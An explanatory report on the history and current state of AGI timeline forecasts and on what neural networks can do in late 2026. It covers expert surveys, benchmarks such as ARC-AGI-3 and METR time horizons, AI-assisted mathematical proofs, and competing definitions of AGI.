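Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Many of his contemporaries were more cautious, though people often cite his failed prediction as typical of the field. In 1972, Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them expected something like human-level AI to take at least 50 years. AI Impacts notes that respondents in recent surveys expect a shorter wait.

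Later forecasts also erred in both directions. Moravec expected general household robots by 2010, which was too early, while Cotra's 2020 forecast was based on much slower progress than has since occurred.

In 2015 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers calculated that a brain does at least 10²¹ operations per second, nearly two million times as many as the fastest supercomputer then managed on a realistic test. Closing that gap would take 21 doublings. Depending on how long each doubling took, computers would catch up in 2037, 2053 or 2078, but he considered a date after 2080 more realistic. He thought it naive to expect general intelligence from much less computation than a brain does, because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years optimising the brain.

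The chips at Colossus 2 can already do about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second in theory, 11 years before Dettmers's earliest date. This comparison overstates their performance, because their operations are less precise than the ones in his test and real programs don't use the chips' full speed. But neural networks work well with low precision, and Dettmers had expected deep learning to do worse than other programs on large machines because its chips must exchange so much data. He remained doubtful, and in December 2025 he again argued from the physical limits of computing in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

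### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys don't rely on one person's judgement. In the best-known series, Katja Grace and colleagues ask researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Years ahead |
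|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the expected wait shrank by 21 years, though only seven had passed. Nearly all of the change in the date came in the year after the 2022 survey, during which ChatGPT appeared. The researchers had not expected this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a slight shift toward later dates in late 2019, when a small group who had answered in 2016 moved their estimate from 2062 to 2076, although that could have been chance.

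There are two strong reasons to be cautious about these dates. Only 21 percent of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, the median was about 120 years when the question was about automating every occupation, but 45 years when it was about every task. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, even though its date for occupations was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people quote the earlier date, for tasks, far more often.

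The respondents' predictions about smaller achievements are easier to check. About six years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed its 32 milestones and judged the experts' timing to be about right overall. Since then, milestones have mostly arrived earlier than the experts predicted. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, but it could by 2023 or 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

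Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

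Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Eighteen months is a short test, and a forecaster who is right about benchmarks may be wrong about when AI can do whole jobs.

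### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Patel asked Andrej Karpathy why useful AI agents would take a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy said that agents could not learn continually, use a computer well or handle enough kinds of input. He had also watched about 15 years of predictions, many of them wrong. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and when he averaged it all out, he said, "it just feels like a decade".

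Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars supports the number better than his intuition does. A truck drove itself in a demonstration in 1986, and he had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, yet driverless cars were still far from replacing human drivers in 2025. He attributes the delay to a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes the same amount of work.

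In Karpathy's five years at Tesla, the team added two or three nines of reliability. At that pace, adding the four nines between 90 percent and 99.999 percent would take roughly seven to ten years. Patel replied that developers can copy software far more cheaply than cars, and that language models already have much of the general understanding that driving systems had to acquire. Karpathy agreed about copying but doubted that language models already have that much understanding.

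Within three months, he had changed his mind about agents for programming. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80 percent to agents in December. He still compared their mistakes to those of a hasty junior programmer. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in March that he had typed hardly any code since then.

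Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy joined the company in May 2026 to help start a team that uses Claude, its AI model, to speed up pretraining research. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October he thought most professionals were still seeing only modest benefits, while a small group was experiencing "the curve going vertical".

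None of these statements gives a new date for AGI. His original forecast runs to about 2035 and could still prove right, but he plainly underestimated how soon agents would become useful to a programmer like him. Other experts changed their minds just as quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes recording a video about why so many of them had come to expect AGI later. Before he published it, opinion had shifted back toward earlier dates.

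### Current forecasts

The people who gave the dates below were not all predicting the same thing, so dates that look contradictory may not be. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) reports the forecasts by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

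| Forecaster | Made in | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | AI that surpasses any human in any specialty | by 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can do an employee's work | about 2035 |
| Superforecasters (median) | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 2047 |
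| AI experts (median) | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 2050 |

The institute's definition requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system could therefore fall short of this definition even if it matched ordinary workers at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is this report's standard for human-level intelligence.

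The medians of 2047 and 2050 are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50 percent only in the late 2050s. If AGI does arrive this century, they see a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065.

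The same panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the experts are also underestimating the pace of progress toward AGI, their 2050 forecast is too late. But AI has advanced faster in programming than in most occupations, and the institute's definition requires success in every occupation.

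## What neural networks can do in late 2026

The best neural networks can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they still fail at a lot of ordinary office work. No single test covers both, and each of the five kinds of test that researchers mainly use for human-level intelligence leaves out something that people do in their jobs.

| Kind of test | What a system has to do | What it leaves out |
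|---|---|---|
| Broad exams | Answer hard questions from many subjects | Long projects and learning on the job |
| Unfamiliar games | Work out the rules and the goal of a new game | Vague goals, chance and other people |
| Length of tasks | Finish work that takes people minutes to days | Most work that a program can't score |
| Lists of feats | Succeed at most of ten very different things | Ordinary work |
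| Mental profile | Match an educated adult in ten abilities | Whether the abilities work together |

### Exams on many subjects

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects its results on other tests. With tools, Astra scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from over a hundred subjects. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks with many steps.

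These percentages mean little without human scores on the same tests. Humanity's Last Exam covers a hundred subjects, and nobody is an expert in all of them, so a score of 57 percent is far beyond what any one person could get. A score of 73 percent on computer-use tasks is less impressive, since many office workers do such tasks all day.

Newer models are doing better on the practical tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports a 5.2-point gain on Agents' Last Exam, to roughly 64.5 percent, at less than a third of the cost. The best model depends on the subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined index, but three points behind it in software engineering.

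An exam question comes with everything needed to answer it, and somebody already knows the answer. At work, people often have to find out what the problem is before they can solve it.

### Unfamiliar games

Games that nobody has seen before are a better test of learning, which Chollet considered the core of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to his grid puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it.

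In May 2026, the best models could hardly play the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in this set-up, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. In the other set-up, OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

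The 99.9 percent score seems the fairer comparison with people, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between the two scores as a reason to doubt OpenAI's claims. Preserving a model's own reasoning gives it no outside information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower score still matters because it suggests that Astra is not very good at deciding what to write down for later, and on a job that lasts for months, its notes may be its only record of its earlier work.

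Astra also learned the games from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's result is good evidence that a trained network can learn something new as efficiently as a person, at least within one session.

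In another set-up, Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so this run can't be compared with theirs. The games are also much more clearly defined than most jobs, with fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite way to win.

### How long a task AI can finish

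The non-profit METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The model's *time horizon* is the human working time at which the predicted chance is 50 percent.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months.

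The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's range is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and so had few failures to show where its limit was. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take (METR, 2026).

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people timed could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then be as short as 5 hours or as long as 28.

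In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers. He points out that a program scores every task, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. His conclusion goes too far, because a model that can't finish a tidy 12-hour task is unlikely to manage a messy one. But he is right that success on the benchmark's tasks doesn't show that a model can do a job.

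In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgment.

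### Lists of feats and mental profiles

In 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Both men regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

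Three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy discovery. A system that did the other seven would still need at least one of these to pass. Hardly any humans could pass. The list is a good test of whether AI can do remarkable things in many fields, but a system could fail it and still match most people at most work.

The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues uses a more ordinary standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult. It draws on *psychometrics*, the science of measuring mental abilities, and gives equal weight to ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, vision, speed and long-term memory. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

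A system can have a high total score and still have a serious weakness. One with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90 percent, yet it would remember nothing from one working day to the next. Psychometric tests work well on people partly because human abilities tend to be correlated, so a short vocabulary test predicts a good deal about someone's reasoning. Those correlations may not hold for a neural network, which can be superb at one task and poor at another that seems closely related.

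### The proofs of autumn 2026

Neural networks have surpassed people most clearly in mathematics. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the proven minimum share of the zeros that fit the hypothesis.

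On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to AGI Society, an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped to put it into Lean. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, based on a line of work that two other mathematicians had started.

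On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had seen as a stepping stone to the full Riemann hypothesis. A 199-page paper, also generated by AI, explained the reasoning. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that people have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

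The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude developed the arguments and did more and more of the work towards the end. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating considers "vastly more important".

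The original proof had about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups confirmed it within a day, but nobody could yet explain how it worked. Claude's description in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean version to 76,000 lines.

These results show that neural networks can do more than repeat what people already know. It is less clear whether they can also invent new concepts, which mathematicians call theory building. Researchers who examined the quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas in a new combination. Keating thinks the November proof uses "completely different ingredients", while his colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell.

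Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because the proof checker Lean can reject a bad argument immediately, and few other fields have a similar tool. Still, Claude went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it in little more than three months, so a list of things AI can't do may soon be out of date.

### Learning from experience

A language model's weights don't change while it works, so it has to rely on notes to carry information from one session to the next. Astra scored much lower when it had only its own notes, which shows how much information a model can lose when writing them.

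Epoch AI tested whether this and other weaknesses matter in practice by giving six models real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This is only one kind of office work, but research and writing about AI ought to suit a language model better than most.

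### Reliability over long work

A model that finishes half of all 12-hour tasks can be much less useful than it sounds. Suppose it is equally likely to go wrong in every hour. It then has a 94 percent chance (0.5^(1/12)) of getting through one hour and a 10 percent chance (0.5^(40/12)) of getting through a 40-hour week. It would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. People also make mistakes every week but usually notice and correct them, so the model's ability to recover matters as much as its error rate.

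AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), between March and October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves trained models to users.

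The success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent in seven months, which means the odds of success nearly tripled. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will complete 90 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in about 16 months, or early 2028. This projection is rough, partly because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that models can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability. The OpenAI figure allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. An estimate for OpenAI based on METR's benchmark is nearly nine hours, 33 times as long.

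Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a more than threefold difference, probably because real work is untidy. Naam also finds that the 80 percent figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict, although four months is a short period.

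### Judgment in research

Models also do poorly on research tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are hard to train for, because no program can check whether a research idea or a philosophical argument is good.

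A model with poor judgment can still help researchers who have better judgment. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam notes that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

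### Has AI reached human level?

Soon after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called it the beginning of the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man defined AGI or named a test for it.

Both had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World, Huang had said AI had reached AGI, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman had described AGI as uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

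Marcus answered Huang by pointing to his ten tasks with Brundage. The AGI Society compared Astra with that list and many older proposals, such as the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It found that nobody had tried Astra on some of the abilities these tests require. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, another model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

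ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove general intelligence.

Other researchers disagree mainly about what "AGI" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do almost anything, even though they were not very good at most things. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark.

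| Who | Has AGI arrived? | What the term has to mean for them to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes, years ago | Able to attempt almost any task, however badly |
| Huang | Yes | Able to produce great commercial value, perhaps only once |
| Brockman | Yes | Able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer |
| Marcus | No | Able to do at least eight of ten difficult feats |
| ARC Prize | Not claimed | Able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently |
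| Bach | No | Able to learn and reason better than people from less data |

Agüera y Arcas is right by his definition, but that definition has nothing to do with human-level intelligence. Huang's earlier definition is also easy to meet, since a single lucky success would be enough. Brockman's is close to this report's standard for human-level intelligence, but the evidence is against his claim. Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, its successor did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and OpenAI's own agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

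Astra would outperform the average person in nearly every academic subject, and most people would do far worse at OpenAI's research tasks. But the average person can start an unfamiliar office job, make mistakes, and be much better at it six months later. None of the five kinds of test lasts long enough to show whether a neural network can do that.
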